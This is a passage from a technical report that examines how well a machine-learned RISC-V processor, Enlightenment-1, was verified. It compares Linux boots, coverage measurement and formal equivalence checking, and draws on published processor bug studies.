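|---|---|---|
| Branches | Ending loops, searching lists, checking for errors | The kernel takes a wrong path or repeats a loop forever |
| Loads and stores | Building the kernel's tables, copying programs into memory | The kernel follows a wrong address |
| Atomic instructions | Claiming shared data | The kernel waits forever for data that is free |
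| Traps (jumps to the kernel after an error or a request) | Serving requests from programs | Programs never get an answer |
| Timer interrupts | Switching between programs | One program keeps the processor |
| Privilege changes | Moving between firmware, kernel and programs | The processor rejects valid instructions or allows forbidden ones |

An early error often stops a boot, because each stage relies on data from the stages before it. If a load returns a wrong address, the kernel reads unrelated data and may treat it as more addresses. After booting, Linux can sometimes close a faulty program and carry on, but early in the boot only the kernel is running.

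A boot also covers the inputs that uniform random tests miss. If, as before, one instruction in 100 is a `beq` that should jump because two registers match, a boot of 67 million instructions tests this case about 670,000 times. Testing it that often with uniform random inputs would take about 3 × 10^18 inputs (calculated for this reference). The processor with the broken `beq` would almost certainly fail to boot, and so would the one whose store-conditional never succeeds.

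It is less clear what the boot shows about virtual memory, which gives each program its own set of addresses. According to Miura and colleagues, the processor has to translate these addresses in hardware, with up to two extra memory reads per translation. The papers' text on Enlightenment-1 doesn't mention a translation unit. If the next-state function receives only one data word per step, the generated logic couldn't do both reads in one step, so translation may have taken several steps or happened in a separate, human-designed circuit. Alternatively, the team may have used a version of Linux without virtual memory.

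### Errors that a boot can hide

A processor with errors can still boot Linux, because a later instruction can overwrite a wrong result before it does any harm, as in Intel's tests of the Pentium 4. *Effective Processor Verification with Logic Fuzzer Enhanced Co-simulation*, by Kabylkas, Thorn and colleagues, describes this as a weakness of any test that checks only the final state. Running the processor alongside a simulator and comparing the two after every instruction is more reliable.

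Miura and colleagues checked their own processor by recording the program counter, the registers and the control and status registers after each simulated instruction, and comparing the record with one from a software simulator. Simulating the 61 million instructions up to the login screen would take more than half an hour. The designers of Enlightenment-1 already had an oracle for the same instruction set, so they could have compared a whole boot the same way. That would have checked tens of millions of steps instead of only whether the boot succeeded, but the papers don't report such a comparison.

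### How many instructions are in a boot?

The team has not published an instruction count for the boot, but counts are available for similar processors. Miura and colleagues' processor, also a 32-bit RISC-V design, executed 66.8 million instructions before Linux showed its login screen. *OpenRISC System-on-Chip Design Emulation* gives about 55 million for a processor with a different instruction set. Enlightenment-1 may have needed several times as many, because it ran a newer kernel and has no multiplier.

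If each of the 66.8 million instructions counted as an independent test, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 4.5 × 10^-8 on the error rate, which is seven nines of accuracy. A processor with an error rate of 10^-9, ten thousand times the reported limit, would have a 94% chance of completing the boot without an error (the 4.5 × 10^-8 and 94% figures were calculated for this report). A successful boot therefore doesn't show whether a processor has nine nines of accuracy or thirteen.

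Longer runs would support a lower error rate, but the chip is slow. The earlier estimate of nine hours for 10^13 instructions assumed one instruction per clock cycle, and the benchmark score suggests a much lower speed. Cheng and colleagues report 16,200 Dhrystone iterations a second. If we assume 500 instructions per iteration, the chip executes about 8.1 million instructions a second, or one every 37 clock cycles, and would take about two weeks to execute 10^13. With 300 or 700 instructions per iteration, it would take 24 or 10 days (all calculated for this reference).

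The low speed is plausible. Miura and colleagues' processor, whose Dhrystone score was close to an Intel 486's, like Enlightenment-1's, executed about 5.6 million instructions a second (calculated for this reference from its clock rate and cycles per instruction). Most of the delay probably comes from waiting for memory. When the QiMeng team removed the part of QiMeng-CPU-v2 that predicts data from memory, its score fell to 16,200 iterations a second, the same as Enlightenment-1's.

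The table below shows the error rates that different runs could support at this speed. These rates are far too low because the table treats every instruction as an independent test. All values were calculated for this reference.

| Run | Instructions | Time on the chip | Error rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Linux boot | 6.7 × 10^7 | 8 seconds | 4.5 × 10^-8 |
| One hour of Dhrystone | 2.9 × 10^10 | 1 hour | 10^-10 |
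| SPEC CINT2000, assuming 10^11 instructions per program | 1.2 × 10^12 | 41 hours | 2.5 × 10^-12 |
| As many instructions as in Intel's tests | 10^13 | 14 days | 3 × 10^-13 |
| Enough for thirteen nines | 3 × 10^13 | 43 days | 10^-13 |

So SPEC could be much stronger evidence than the boot if the team ran all twelve programs with large inputs. With small inputs, the total could be a hundred times lower.

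Forty-three days of testing would not have been unusual for a processor. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* notes that verifying K486, an earlier processor compatible with the Intel 486, took more than 190 days, and uses this figure to show how much time automated design saves. But supporting thirteen nines with runs on a single chip would have taken about 200 times as long as the five-hour design process (calculated for this reference).

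### What the successor's tests add

The team reported 10^12 correct instructions for QiMeng-CPU-v2, equivalent to about 15,000 Linux boots. If the instructions were independent, they would support an error rate of 3 × 10^-12, or eleven nines of accuracy. The boot count and error rate are this report's own calculations.

This result may also be indirect evidence for Enlightenment-1. Both processors implement the same instruction set, and the successor's design process starts from a processor that executes one instruction at a time. Cheng and colleagues say the older BSD method can generate this starting design. If they used the logic of Enlightenment-1, the successor's tests also exercised much of that logic. But the paper doesn't identify the starting design, and the team could have corrected errors in it before using it.

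### Why a second boot adds little

The rule of three requires independent tests, but repeated runs of one program are almost completely dependent on each other. Enlightenment-1's logic has no hidden state, so a step that gives the right answer once will give it every time the same inputs recur, unless the physical chip malfunctions. Repeating the step with those inputs therefore provides no new information about the logic.

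A second boot differs slightly from the first because timer interrupts arrive at different points in the program and data from the network or the clock changes. If the timer interrupts the processor 250 times a second, a common setting, an eight-second boot includes about 2,000 interrupts (calculated for this reference). The second boot would therefore test about 2,000 new interrupt positions and some new data, rather than another 67 million independent cases.

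Dhrystone is an extreme example because it repeats one short loop with nearly the same numbers each time. An hour-long run executes 29 billion instructions but tests hardly anything new after the first few iterations.

A single boot contains a lot of repetition, because the kernel copies memory, searches tables and waits for devices in loops. If each group of 1,000 instructions tested just one thing, the boot would amount to about 67,000 independent tests, and the supported error rate would rise to 4.5 × 10^-5, or four nines of accuracy (calculated for this reference). The real amount of repetition is unknown, so nobody can calculate a reliable error rate from the instruction count alone.

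### Bugs in processors that boot Linux

Many other processors have booted Linux despite containing design errors. Researchers usually find these errors by fuzzing, which means running many automatically generated programs and looking for results that differ from a simulator's or another processor's.

In 2021, Kabylkas and colleagues studied CVA6, BlackParrot and BOOM, three open-source RISC-V designs. All three had gone through several tape-outs and, according to their developers, ran Linux. The researchers compared each processor with a simulator after every instruction and found nine bugs. They then disturbed the processors in ways that should not have affected the results, such as making a buffer appear full when it still had room. This raised the total to thirteen without any new test programs.

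More than half of these bugs involved functions for operating systems, but a well-behaved Linux would not have triggered most of them. Kabylkas and colleagues conclude that booting Linux is "far from saying that the core is verified". The 2024 paper on Enlightenment-1 cites their study as a source of test-generation techniques.

Other projects had similar results. *TheHuzz* (2022) reports bugs found by testing four open-source processors, all of which can run a modern Linux system. One of them, or1200, had been in use for more than two decades. *ProcessorFuzz* (2022) favours test programs that change the control and status registers in new ways, and found eight new bugs in established RISC-V processors. This approach would suit Enlightenment-1 because these registers probably make up a large share of its input bits.

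Bugs also remain in commercial chips. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) tested eight RISC-V processors from three manufacturers, all on sale and running Linux. The test program ran the same short instruction sequences on every chip and reported any chip whose results differed from the majority's. It was designed to favour instructions that real software seldom uses.

The researchers found four security flaws. The most serious, GhostWrite, affects two processors made by T-Head, the C910 and C920. It lets an ordinary program write to any physical memory address and so take control of the computer. The other three let an ordinary program halt the processor. These chips were already running in laptops and cloud servers, so they had executed far more instructions than one Linux boot requires. The flaws went unnoticed because normal programs don't contain the instruction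 sequences that trigger them.

GhostWrite itself couldn't occur in Enlightenment-1, because it involves vector instructions, which the processor doesn't have. Enlightenment-1 might handle invalid instructions well, because about 95% of uniformly random examples would have contained an invalid instruction.

*SimFuzz* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 42 test cases that had exposed earlier bugs in RISC-V processors. Slightly changing their instructions revealed 17 bugs, 14 of them new. Four were in XiangShan, a fast open-source processor that also runs Linux, and one was a known bug in BOOM. The other 12 were in NEMU, the simulator that serves as XiangShan's oracle (counted for this report from the published list).

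In one of the XiangShan bugs, an encryption instruction that should accept only settings 0 to 10 also ran with larger values. An earlier fuzzer had missed this bug despite starting from real programs, including SPEC benchmarks. In another, the processor gives the operating system the wrong address for an error, but only when a load instruction uses a misaligned address and address translation also fails. A normal boot would rarely, if ever, produce this combination.

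The 12 simulator bugs matter for Enlightenment-1 because the program would have learned any errors in its oracle. Thomas and colleagues also found instruction sequences that crashed QEMU, an emulator the Chinese team mentions as a possible oracle.

### How far the comparison applies

The bug counts can't be used to estimate how many errors Enlightenment-1 contains. In *Encarsia*, Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues argue that the number of new bugs is a poor measure even for comparing fuzzers, because bugs become harder to find as a design matures.

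The processors in these studies are also more complicated than Enlightenment-1. Most work on several instructions at once, and some execute them out of order. Bugs often come from unusual interactions between instructions in progress at the same time. Enlightenment-1 can't have that kind of bug because it finishes each instruction before it starts the next.

Enlightenment-1 could, however, have errors that a human-designed processor would be unlikely to contain. An engineer normally designs one circuit to compare two numbers and uses it for every pair of registers, so if it works for one pair, it will probably work for the others. The BSD program shares logic between register pairs only if it puts their nodes in the same cluster and finds no difference between them in its samples. Otherwise, each pair can have its own logic and its own errors.

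Real programs may not reveal such errors, because compilers use some registers much more than others. A boot could compare one pair of registers a million times and never compare another pair. A successful boot is evidence about all register pairs in a human-designed processor, because they share a circuit, but in Enlightenment-1 it is strong evidence only about the pairs that the software used.

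Running Linux does make the chip easier to test further. The program Thomas and colleagues used needs no access to a processor's design and works on any system with Linux, although they tested only 64-bit chips. It ran up to 59,205 test instructions a second on one processor core, which is about five billion a day (calculated for this reference). That is still far too few to establish an accuracy of thirteen nines, but a day of deliberately unusual instructions would be more likely to expose a rare error than thousands of further boots.

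## What would coverage measurements have added?

Coverage is a record of which instructions earlier tests have exercised, and a tester needs it to choose unusual ones to run next. The papers on Enlightenment-1 report an accuracy, a Linux boot and benchmark scores, but no coverage, so readers can't tell whether the tests ever included, for example, a jump to an invalid address or an atomic instruction that failed.

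### How coverage-driven verification works

About 70% of real chip projects use coverage to steer their test generators, according to *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* (2025). Monaco, Holloway and Raina, in *Functional Verification Methodology for the PowerPC 604 Microprocessor*, describe an early example from the 1990s. The usual process has seven steps:

1. Write a plan. Engineers go through the specification and note everything the design must do. The PowerPC team wrote separate plans for single units, for behaviour that programs can see and for the processor's internal workings.
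2. List conditions. They turn the plan into events that software can recognise during a test, such as "a load caused an error". They can also combine events, for example by requiring every type of instruction to meet every type of delay.
3. Generate constrained random tests. A generator writes random programs within limits that the engineers set. The PowerPC generator had hundreds of settings, including the probability that a branch jumps forward or backward.
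4. Compare results. The design and an oracle, which verification engineers usually call a reference model, run the same program. Any difference is a failure.
5. Measure coverage. Small monitoring programs record which conditions occurred.
6. Redirect the tests. Engineers change the generator's settings, or write tests by hand, to reach the missing conditions.
7. Sign off. The team stops when the design meets criteria that it set in advance.

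A simulated boot of a simple operating system was one of several criteria for the tape-out of the PowerPC 604. The others included a period without new errors and a target number of simulated clock cycles.

Sometimes tests don't reach a condition because it cannot occur. For one of the PowerPC's buffers, the engineers listed 133 events and observed 120. They examined the other 13 with a designer and concluded that none could occur. Monaco and colleagues recommend turning such events into error checks, so that a test fails if one happens.

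### Code coverage and functional coverage

Code coverage measures which parts of the design's source code the tests have exercised. It can track which lines have run, which branches of "if" statements have been taken and which signals have switched between 0 and 1. Software generates the list of items to track automatically from the code.

Functional coverage records which conditions in the plan have been tested, so people or a written specification must supply the list. This difference from code coverage matters most when a designer has left something out. If a processor has no logic for misaligned jumps, tests can exercise every line of its code without revealing the omission. A functional condition for misaligned jumps would remain uncovered until someone wrote a test for it, and that test would fail.

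lowRISC's *Coverage Plan*, which covers the open-source RISC-V processor Ibex, divides functional coverage further. Architectural coverage comes from the instruction set, and software can calculate it from a list of executed instructions. Microarchitectural coverage depends on how a particular processor works inside, such as which stage of its pipeline is waiting.

### Coverage of one branch instruction

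On a processor like Enlightenment-1, every instruction must start at an address divisible by four. A `beq` (jump-if-equal) instruction can point to an address that is divisible by two but not by four. The processor must then report an error, but only if it would take the jump.

The table lists eight conditions for a `beq` that names two different registers. The fifth column gives the expected number of hits in 2^40 uniform random inputs, assuming a correctly aligned program counter. The last column assumes that the compiler produced no misaligned targets, which is normally the case. Both columns were worked out for this reference.

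| Register values | Direction | Target | Correct result | Expected random hits | Hit by a Linux boot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Forward | Aligned | Jump taken | 0.06 | Yes |
| Equal | Backward | Aligned | Jump taken | 0.06 | Yes |
| Equal | Forward | Misaligned | Error | 0.06 | No |
| Equal | Backward | Misaligned | Error | 0.06 | No |
| Unequal | Forward | Aligned | Not taken | 260 million | Yes |
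| Unequal | Backward | Aligned | Not taken | 260 million | Yes |
| Unequal | Forward | Misaligned | Not taken, no error | 260 million | No |
| Unequal | Backward | Misaligned | Not taken, no error | 260 million | No |

A trillion random inputs and a Linux boot would together probably cover six of the eight conditions. They would miss the two in which the processor must report an error, which a short handwritten program could test. The Enlightenment-1 team may have run such a program, but nobody else can tell without a coverage table.

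The choice of conditions also matters. If the list contained only "taken" and "not taken", 2^40 random inputs would reach 100% coverage. About 34 million of them would be `beq` instructions that name the same register twice (calculated for this reference), and about half of those would jump because their target is aligned. The faulty processor from the earlier example, which never jumps when two different registers hold equal values, would handle all 34 million correctly.

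### What Intel found on the Pentium 4

Bentley reports that by tape-out, Intel was tracking almost 2.5 million conditions within single units of the Pentium 4 and had hit almost 90% of them. It had also hit 75% of more than 250,000 conditions that involved several units. Intel had therefore not hit roughly 310,000 of the conditions it was tracking (calculated for this reference).

Intel's engineers used those percentages to choose further tests. Most of their tests of the processor's internal workings came from random generators, which could easily have exercised the same areas repeatedly and missed others. The percentages don't measure correctness, and Intel did not treat them as if they did.

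Intel's team wrote 12,000 tests to explore the whole instruction set, but the tests covered less than 10% of the possible paths through the microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out a processor's more complicated instructions.

Many of the missing paths dealt with memory errors such as page faults, which occur when a program uses an address that the operating system has not yet connected to physical memory. The test writers had avoided page faults because handling them took many clock cycles on an already slow simulation. After the engineers changed the tests to include these paths, they found several new bugs.

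Even if all 12,000 tests had passed, nobody could have told from the pass rate that the logic for page faults was untested. Enlightenment-1 could have untested logic too, because its designers, who needed up to a million examples per node, also had a reason to prefer short, simple ones.

For processors before the Pentium 4, Intel's engineers had relied on tests inherited from previous projects. Bentley describes the tests' coverage as unknown and their quality as doubtful. Many turned out to check for bugs in earlier processors. When the team ran the tests on the Pentium 4 as a late cross-check, it found nothing important. The designers of Enlightenment-1 also took examples from existing programs and test collections, so the size of those collections doesn't show how much of the instruction set they exercised.

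### Coverage of two open processors

The Pentium 4 is far more complicated than Enlightenment-1. Ibex and CV32E40P are closer comparisons, since both are small 32-bit RISC-V processors that execute instructions in order. Both projects also publish their verification records.

lowRISC, the organisation that maintains Ibex, reports more than 90% code coverage and more than 90% functional coverage for the version in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. It describes verification as almost complete but "not yet closed". In lowRISC's *Verification Stages*, the checklist for the final stage, which requires 100% of both, is marked as not started.

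The 90% for functional coverage is an average over the items in the plan, not the share of all conditions that the tests have hit. lowRISC chose this method because a few items combine so many events that they would dominate a simple count. The method can change the result greatly, so a report of coverage, like one of accuracy, needs to state what the percentage measures. Suppose a plan has nine items with ten conditions each, all hit, and a tenth item with 10,000 conditions, of which 2,000 were hit. The average is 92%, but the tests have hit only 21% of the conditions (calculated for this reference).

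Ibex's memory protection shows why the last few per cent of coverage are hard to reach. This feature lets software forbid access to chosen regions of memory. A random setting can easily leave the processor with no region it may run code from, and the test then makes hardly any progress. lowRISC calls its random generation "very inefficient" for these combinations and plans to look for better methods.

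The OpenHW Foundation develops CV32E40P, which began as a university design at ETH Zurich. For version 2, OpenHW Foundation (2025) lists 32,666 tests in the final run, of which three failed, all because they timed out. The code coverage report still had 17 gaps, all in the unit that controls the pipeline.

Engineers suspected that two of the missing branches were impossible to reach, and a formal tool proved it. The team left the code as it was because changing it so late would have meant repeating long verification runs (OpenHW Foundation, 2025). However, engineers found two of the 20 bugs attributed to simulation by examining other parts of the code that no test had reached, according to OpenHW Foundation's *Verification*.

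The record for version 1 is less favourable to random testing. Of the 18 problems that simulation exposed in that version, handwritten tests found ten, comparison with a simulator after each step found six, and constrained random programs found two. The categories overlap, because a random program also needs something to compare its results with, but the counts still suggest that a project can find many errors with simple, targeted tests. Coverage helps such a project decide which tests to write next and when it has written enough.

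### What the Enlightenment-1 team knew about coverage

The omission is surprising because members of the team had worked on coverage for years. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* explains the feedback loop in its review of earlier work and says that engineers have used it for Intel's x86 processors, PowerPC and Godson, a Chinese processor family.

For Godson, it cites *Coverage Directed Test Generation* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2008). Two of that study's five authors, Yunji Chen and Qi Guo, also worked on Enlightenment-1, and Chen is the corresponding author of the 2024 paper. Chen also co-wrote *A Survey on Coverage Directed Generation Technology* (Shen, Wei and Chen, 2009). Both men contributed to *Designing an Effective Constraint Solver in Coverage Directed Test Generation* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2009), which describes software for producing tests that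 satisfy many constraints at once. Their group used the software to verify an embedded processor.

Another project at the institute shows how much the choice of tests can matter. *A Coverage Directed Test Generation Platform for Microprocessors Using Genetic Approach* used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the most successful settings, to steer random tests of the Godson-1 processor. After about 600 million simulated instructions each, the steered tests had reached 91.7% coverage and the original generator 83.3%, so steering halved the share of conditions missed.

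*Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* gives no list of coverage conditions and no coverage percentage for either the training examples or the validation tests. But the Enlightenment-1 team may well have measured coverage. It took its examples from normal processor verification, and some may have come from a generator of this kind.

Designers of simple processors have often managed without measuring coverage. *Shadow model and coverage driven processor verification using SystemVerilog*, an engineer's account in Tech Design Forum, reports that the chip company Hyperstone once considered handwritten tests, an operating system boot and some application programs sufficient. Hyperstone added random tests and functional coverage when its processors became more complex. Enlightenment-1 has a simple instruction set and no pipeline, so its published tests look fairly normal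 by Hyperstone's older standard. However, Hyperstone used that standard for circuits that people had designed and could read.

### Code coverage of a machine-generated circuit

Line coverage of the Verilog that the program generated from its graph would be almost meaningless. If each node became one statement that is always active, as seems likely, a simulator would evaluate every statement for the first input and report 100% coverage.

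It would be more informative to record which of the graph's roughly two million exits the tests took. If no test took an exit, the only evidence for the logic below it would be the samples the program drew while building the circuit. Some exits could be hard to reach by chance. If the only path to a node requires 40 bits to have particular values, about one uniform random input in a trillion will reach it (calculated for this reference).

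A tester could fill these gaps more easily here than in an ordinary processor. No path should test the same bit twice, because each expansion removes a bit from the function below. The tester can therefore reach any node by setting the bits along any path to it and choosing the remaining bits at random. Testing every exit once would take only about two million tests. Some of these inputs would describe states that never occur in real use, so they might reveal errors that do no harm.

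Full coverage of the graph would still miss the method's most dangerous errors. When the program wrongly replaces a function with a constant, it creates no nodes for the missing logic, so a coverage measurement has nothing to mark as untested. If the comparison in `beq` had become a constant 0, tests could cover every remaining node even though the instruction was broken. Wrongly merging two functions has a similar effect, because inputs for either function exercise the shared node.

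The results would also be hard to interpret. When CV32E40P's engineers found an unreached branch, they could look up the line in the controller and ask what it was for. In Enlightenment-1, a gap would appear as a long list of bit values with no stated purpose. A coverage percentage for the raw graph also would not apply to the much smaller finished core.

### Coverage based on the instruction set

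Functional coverage avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how the circuit works. A condition such as "`beq` jumped backward because two different registers were equal" refers only to the instruction, the register values and the result. RISC-V International, the organisation responsible for the instruction set, writes the conditions for its certification tests this way so that they apply to any RISC-V processor.

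Preparing the list would not have required much human work. *Planning for RISC-V Success* (Gouedo, Aubert and colleagues) describes a program that generates coverage code from a machine-readable description of the instruction set. The program produced about 3,600 lines for the 120 standard instructions of CV32E40P version 2. At the same rate, Enlightenment-1's roughly 50 instructions would need around 1,500 lines (calculated for this reference).

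For an instruction that reads one register, the generated conditions require tests to use every possible register, positive and negative values, and both 0 and 1 in each of the 32 bits. They also require four extreme values, such as the largest positive number. A test set could meet all these conditions and still compare only a few pairs of registers.

A coverage plan for a human-designed processor can usually group similar cases or leave out some combinations. lowRISC puts addition and subtraction in one category for its microarchitectural coverage because Ibex handles them almost identically. It also doesn't test every control register with every instruction that can access that register, since all these instructions use the same internal connection. The program that designed Enlightenment-1 may have built separate logic for different instructions or register pairs, so a coverage plan for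 that processor should list more combinations.

This would take little time. There are 992 ordered pairs of different registers, so the eight conditions for `beq` become 7,936. RISC-V has six branch instructions of this kind, which gives 47,616 conditions in all. If each test took 100 instructions, including setup, the chip could run them all in less than a second at its estimated speed, compared with the 43 days needed to support thirteen nines.

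Random choice would take longer, which is why engineers redirect their tests. If a generator picked one of the 7,936 `beq` conditions at random each time, it would reach 90% of them after about 18,000 tests but would need about 76,000 on average to reach them all. A generator that skipped the conditions it had already covered would need only 7,936. (All the figures in this and the previous paragraph were calculated for this reference.)

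The team could still measure the architectural coverage of its earlier tests without looking inside the chip. It would only need to run the same Linux system and benchmark programs on a software simulator and record the instructions. The exact timing of interrupts might differ, but the results would show which instructions, register pairs and errors the programs had exercised.

### Covered conditions that still fail

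A condition counts as covered if it occurs during a test, even if the processor handles it incorrectly and the test doesn't check the result. A Linux boot could cover thousands of conditions while directly checking few of them, so coverage is most useful when the test also compares the processor's results with the expected ones after every instruction.

A condition can also be too broad. Intel's rare multiplication bug occurred only when both numbers had a particular pattern, so tests could have covered "multiply and round up" a billion times without triggering it. Listing every pair of numbers as a separate condition would avoid the problem, but the list would be as long as the set of all possible inputs.

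The PowerPC team found that tests can cover an exact condition and still miss an error if they reach that condition in an unnatural way. One unit received a first warning when a waiting area had one free place left and a second when the area was full. Because of a bug, the unit could ignore the second warning while it was responding to the first, and then overwrite waiting data. To save time, the engineers had used a program that forced the area to be full at once, so their tests covered the full state but skipped the step before it and missed the bug. Ordinary random tests found it later.

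Software that generates tests only to raise a coverage percentage increases this risk. Aviation standards require tests to reach set levels of code coverage, and engineers have good tools for generating such tests automatically. But Gay, Staats and colleagues warn in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* that much less is known about how well these tests find faults. For instance, a generator could cover "`beq` taken" by always comparing a register with itself.

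Finally, a coverage percentage includes only the conditions that someone thought to list. According to a note at the top of Ibex's plan, it does not yet account for branch prediction, in which the processor guesses which way a branch will go. Tests could therefore reach 100% coverage of the plan without properly exercising that feature.

For a learned circuit, the missing conditions may be ones that no engineer would expect. In an adder designed by a person, the sum of x1 and x2 doesn't depend on x20. But the BSD program may test any of the roughly 1,800 input bits to compute an output, so a false constant could make the sum wrong only when a certain bit of x20 is 1. An ordinary coverage plan wouldn't combine every addition with every bit of every unrelated register. A tester could change the unrelated bits at random and check that the sum stays the same, but this would again cover only a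 sample of the combinations.

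## What would formal verification have established, and was it possible?

An engineer can use formal verification to check, for all values of the three registers at once, whether the sum of x1 and x2 ever depends on x20. Cheng and colleagues reported no such proof for Enlightenment-1. They state in the preprint that formal methods did not apply to their problem because they had only input-output examples. That is a good reason for not using these methods to build the circuit, but it doesn't explain why they reported no proof for the finished circuit, since they had several things to compare it with.

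### How a solver compares two circuits

To check two circuits for equivalence, an engineer connects both to the same inputs. For each pair of matching outputs, the engineer adds a gate that gives 1 if the two differ, then combines these gates with an OR. The result is 1 exactly when the circuits differ in at least one output. A SAT solver then searches for an input that makes the result 1. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the circuits compute the same function.

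The solver doesn't have to try every input. For example, an engineer can build the three-bit function f from the BDD example as (x1 OR x2) AND x3 or as (x1 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x3). If x3 is 0, both circuits give 0, so the solver can rule out a difference on four of the eight inputs in one step. If x3 and x1 are both 1, both circuits give 1, which rules out two more. The circuits agree on the remaining two inputs, so they are equivalent. In a large circuit, one such step can rule out an enormous number of inputs. When a set of choices leads to a dead end, a modern solver also records the combination that caused it and avoids that combination from then on.

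A solver can be equally quick at finding errors. Suppose the BSD program had wrongly replaced the comparison in `beq` with a constant 0, and an engineer used a solver to check the result against a correct circuit. The two circuits disagree only when x1 and x2 match in all 32 bits. The solver can set one bit of x1 to 0, which forces the corresponding bit of x2 to be 0, and repeat this for the other pairs. It finds a counterexample after 32 choices, while uniform random testing needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average (calculated for this reference).

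In the worst case, the search still takes exponentially long. Solvers do best when the two circuits have similar internal parts that they can match one by one, and they often fail on multipliers.

### From one step to a whole program

A proof about the next-state function covers programs of any length. If two processors start with the same register contents and always compute the same next state from the same state and inputs, they will never diverge.

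An engineer can also check a processor against written rules instead of a second circuit, often by bounded model checking. The engineer makes k copies of the processor's logic, one for each clock cycle, and connects the register outputs of each copy to the inputs of the next. A solver then searches for a series of inputs that breaks a rule within k cycles of a reset. If it finds none, the rule holds for those k cycles, but an error that takes longer to appear could remain.

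YosysHQ's *Verification procedure* describes riscv-formal, a collection of such checks for RISC-V processors. Each instruction has its own check, which tests whether the processor's state changes as the instruction set requires. For `beq`, the solver can choose any register values, any address and any jump target, so this check covers all eight conditions in the earlier coverage table. Other checks test whether each instruction starts at the address the previous one set, whether a register returns the value last written to it, and whether the processor ever freezes.

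RISC-V International gives an example of an error that this approach can find. A processor reported a misaligned address for `blt` ("branch if less than") even when the condition was false and it should not have jumped. Formal verification exposed the error although nobody had looked for that case, which a tester using simulation would have had to think of first.

The limit of k cycles matters for most processors because they have several instructions in progress at once. Enlightenment-1, as the papers describe it, has no hidden state, so everything it can do happens in one step from some combination of register contents. If those contents are left unconstrained in the solver, one copy of the logic is enough for a complete proof.

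The riscv-formal checks would have covered only part of the instruction set. YosysHQ lists support for the base instructions, multiplication, compressed instructions and bit manipulation, but not for the atomic extension. The team would have had to write its own checks for 11 atomic instructions, including the store-conditional, which can fail completely while barely affecting the error rate on random inputs.

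### Did the team have only examples?

Cheng and colleagues accept in a footnote that formal methods can guarantee 100% accuracy, but say that these methods need a formal specification as input. They add that their own method works well with existing formal tools such as Formality, a commercial equivalence checker.

The argument is sound for the design step, because the BSD method is meant to work without a specification. Checking the circuit afterwards is a separate task, and a formal specification for RISC-V existed before Enlightenment-1 went to the manufacturer in December 2021. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports that RISC-V International chose a model written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, as an official reference in 2020.

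Using the Sail model was harder then than it is now. Hardware verification tools don't accept Sail, so Ploix and colleagues wrote a prototype compiler that translates it into SystemVerilog, an extended form of Verilog. Before that, engineers had to translate it by hand. In a 2021 project on another RISC-V processor, translating by hand took so much effort that the researchers checked only instructions that finished without an error. But Enlightenment-1 has only about 50 instructions, and riscv-formal already described most of them in Verilog.

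The oracle could also have served as a specification. If it was a software simulator, its source code defines what every instruction does. YosysHQ describes a check of this kind, in which a solver compares riscv-formal's instruction models with the C code of the Spike simulator. QEMU, the simulator the team mentions, would have been harder to use because it translates programs into another processor's instructions while running them.

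The team could reply that a formal specification would defeat the purpose of the project. This is a stronger argument than the one in the footnote. Ploix and colleagues write the translated Sail model as

Spec: S × I → S

where S is the set of register contents that a program can see and I contains the instruction, interrupts and data from memory. This has the same form as the next-state function that the BSD program had to learn. The translated model is itself a combinational circuit description, so an engineer could in principle feed it to a synthesis tool and get a processor's logic without any learning. For an instruction set with a good formal model, nobody needs to learn the circuit from examples.

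But this justifies withholding the specification only from the learning program, and the people who evaluate the result can still use it. Researchers usually test a learning method on a problem with a known answer so that they can check the output. A proof after the last repair would not have changed the design process, and it would have been better evidence that the method can be trusted with circuits that have no specification.

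The team could also have used the solver inside the repair loop, with an equivalence checker serving as the teacher in Angluin's model of learning. Each counterexample it found would have been another input-output example, so the program could have used it without any change to the BSD method. The loop would have ended with a proof instead of a long run of successful tests, but it might have needed a great many repairs, because each counterexample can expose just one of many wrong constants.

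### The human-made processor

The team also had a second circuit, the hand-designed core from its comparison of design times. Cheng and colleagues call it CPU-Man and say that its internal registers behave exactly like those of the learned processor. An equivalence check between the two could have worked as follows:

1. Match every register bit in Enlightenment-1 with the same bit in CPU-Man.
2. Treat the current register contents as free inputs, so that only the combinational logic remains.
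3. For each of the 1,826 output bits, join the two circuits and run a solver.
4. Trace each counterexample through the BSD, repair the faulty node and repeat the check.

The chip's published area suggests that the first step would have been easy for Enlightenment-1. Its registers take up 11,457 square micrometres, which is between six and seven square micrometres for each of its roughly 1,700 bits of state (calculated for this reference). That is a normal size for a one-bit register at 65 nanometres, so the core has little room for registers beyond those in the next-state function.

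It is less certain how CPU-Man could be compared with Enlightenment-1. "Exactly the same behavior" could mean that CPU-Man has the same registers and updates them in the same clock cycle, or only that programs read the same values on both processors. If CPU-Man has a pipeline, it has extra registers with no counterpart in Enlightenment-1. An engineer would then have to compare the two over several cycles, which is harder but still possible.

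Some counterexamples would also be harmless. RISC-V stores the privilege level in two bits but defines only three levels, so the fourth combination should never occur. The two processors could respond to it differently without affecting any program. Engineers exclude such states and prove that no permitted state leads to an excluded one.

The papers report no equivalence check against CPU-Man. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* says the design flow ended with a "verification-passed" netlist, and that verification might have included a run of Formality. Engineers normally use tools like Formality to confirm that synthesis has not changed a circuit's function. A pass would prove only that the netlist matches the learned Verilog, including any errors in it. The table compares this check with the others the team could have run.

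| Check | What it would establish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Netlist against learned Verilog | Synthesis added no errors | Every error in the learned circuit |
| Enlightenment-1 against CPU-Man | Both compute the same next state | Errors that both processors share |
| riscv-formal | Base instructions work for all register values | Atomic instructions |
| Enlightenment-1 against the Sail model | The processor follows the official model | Errors in the model and features it doesn't describe |

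If CPU-Man was the oracle, which the papers leave open, a successful equivalence check would have proved an accuracy of exactly 100%.

### Was the circuit small enough?

A solver is more likely to run out of time or memory on a larger circuit. Judging by its area, the finished core has about 200,000 gates, not the published 4.27 million.

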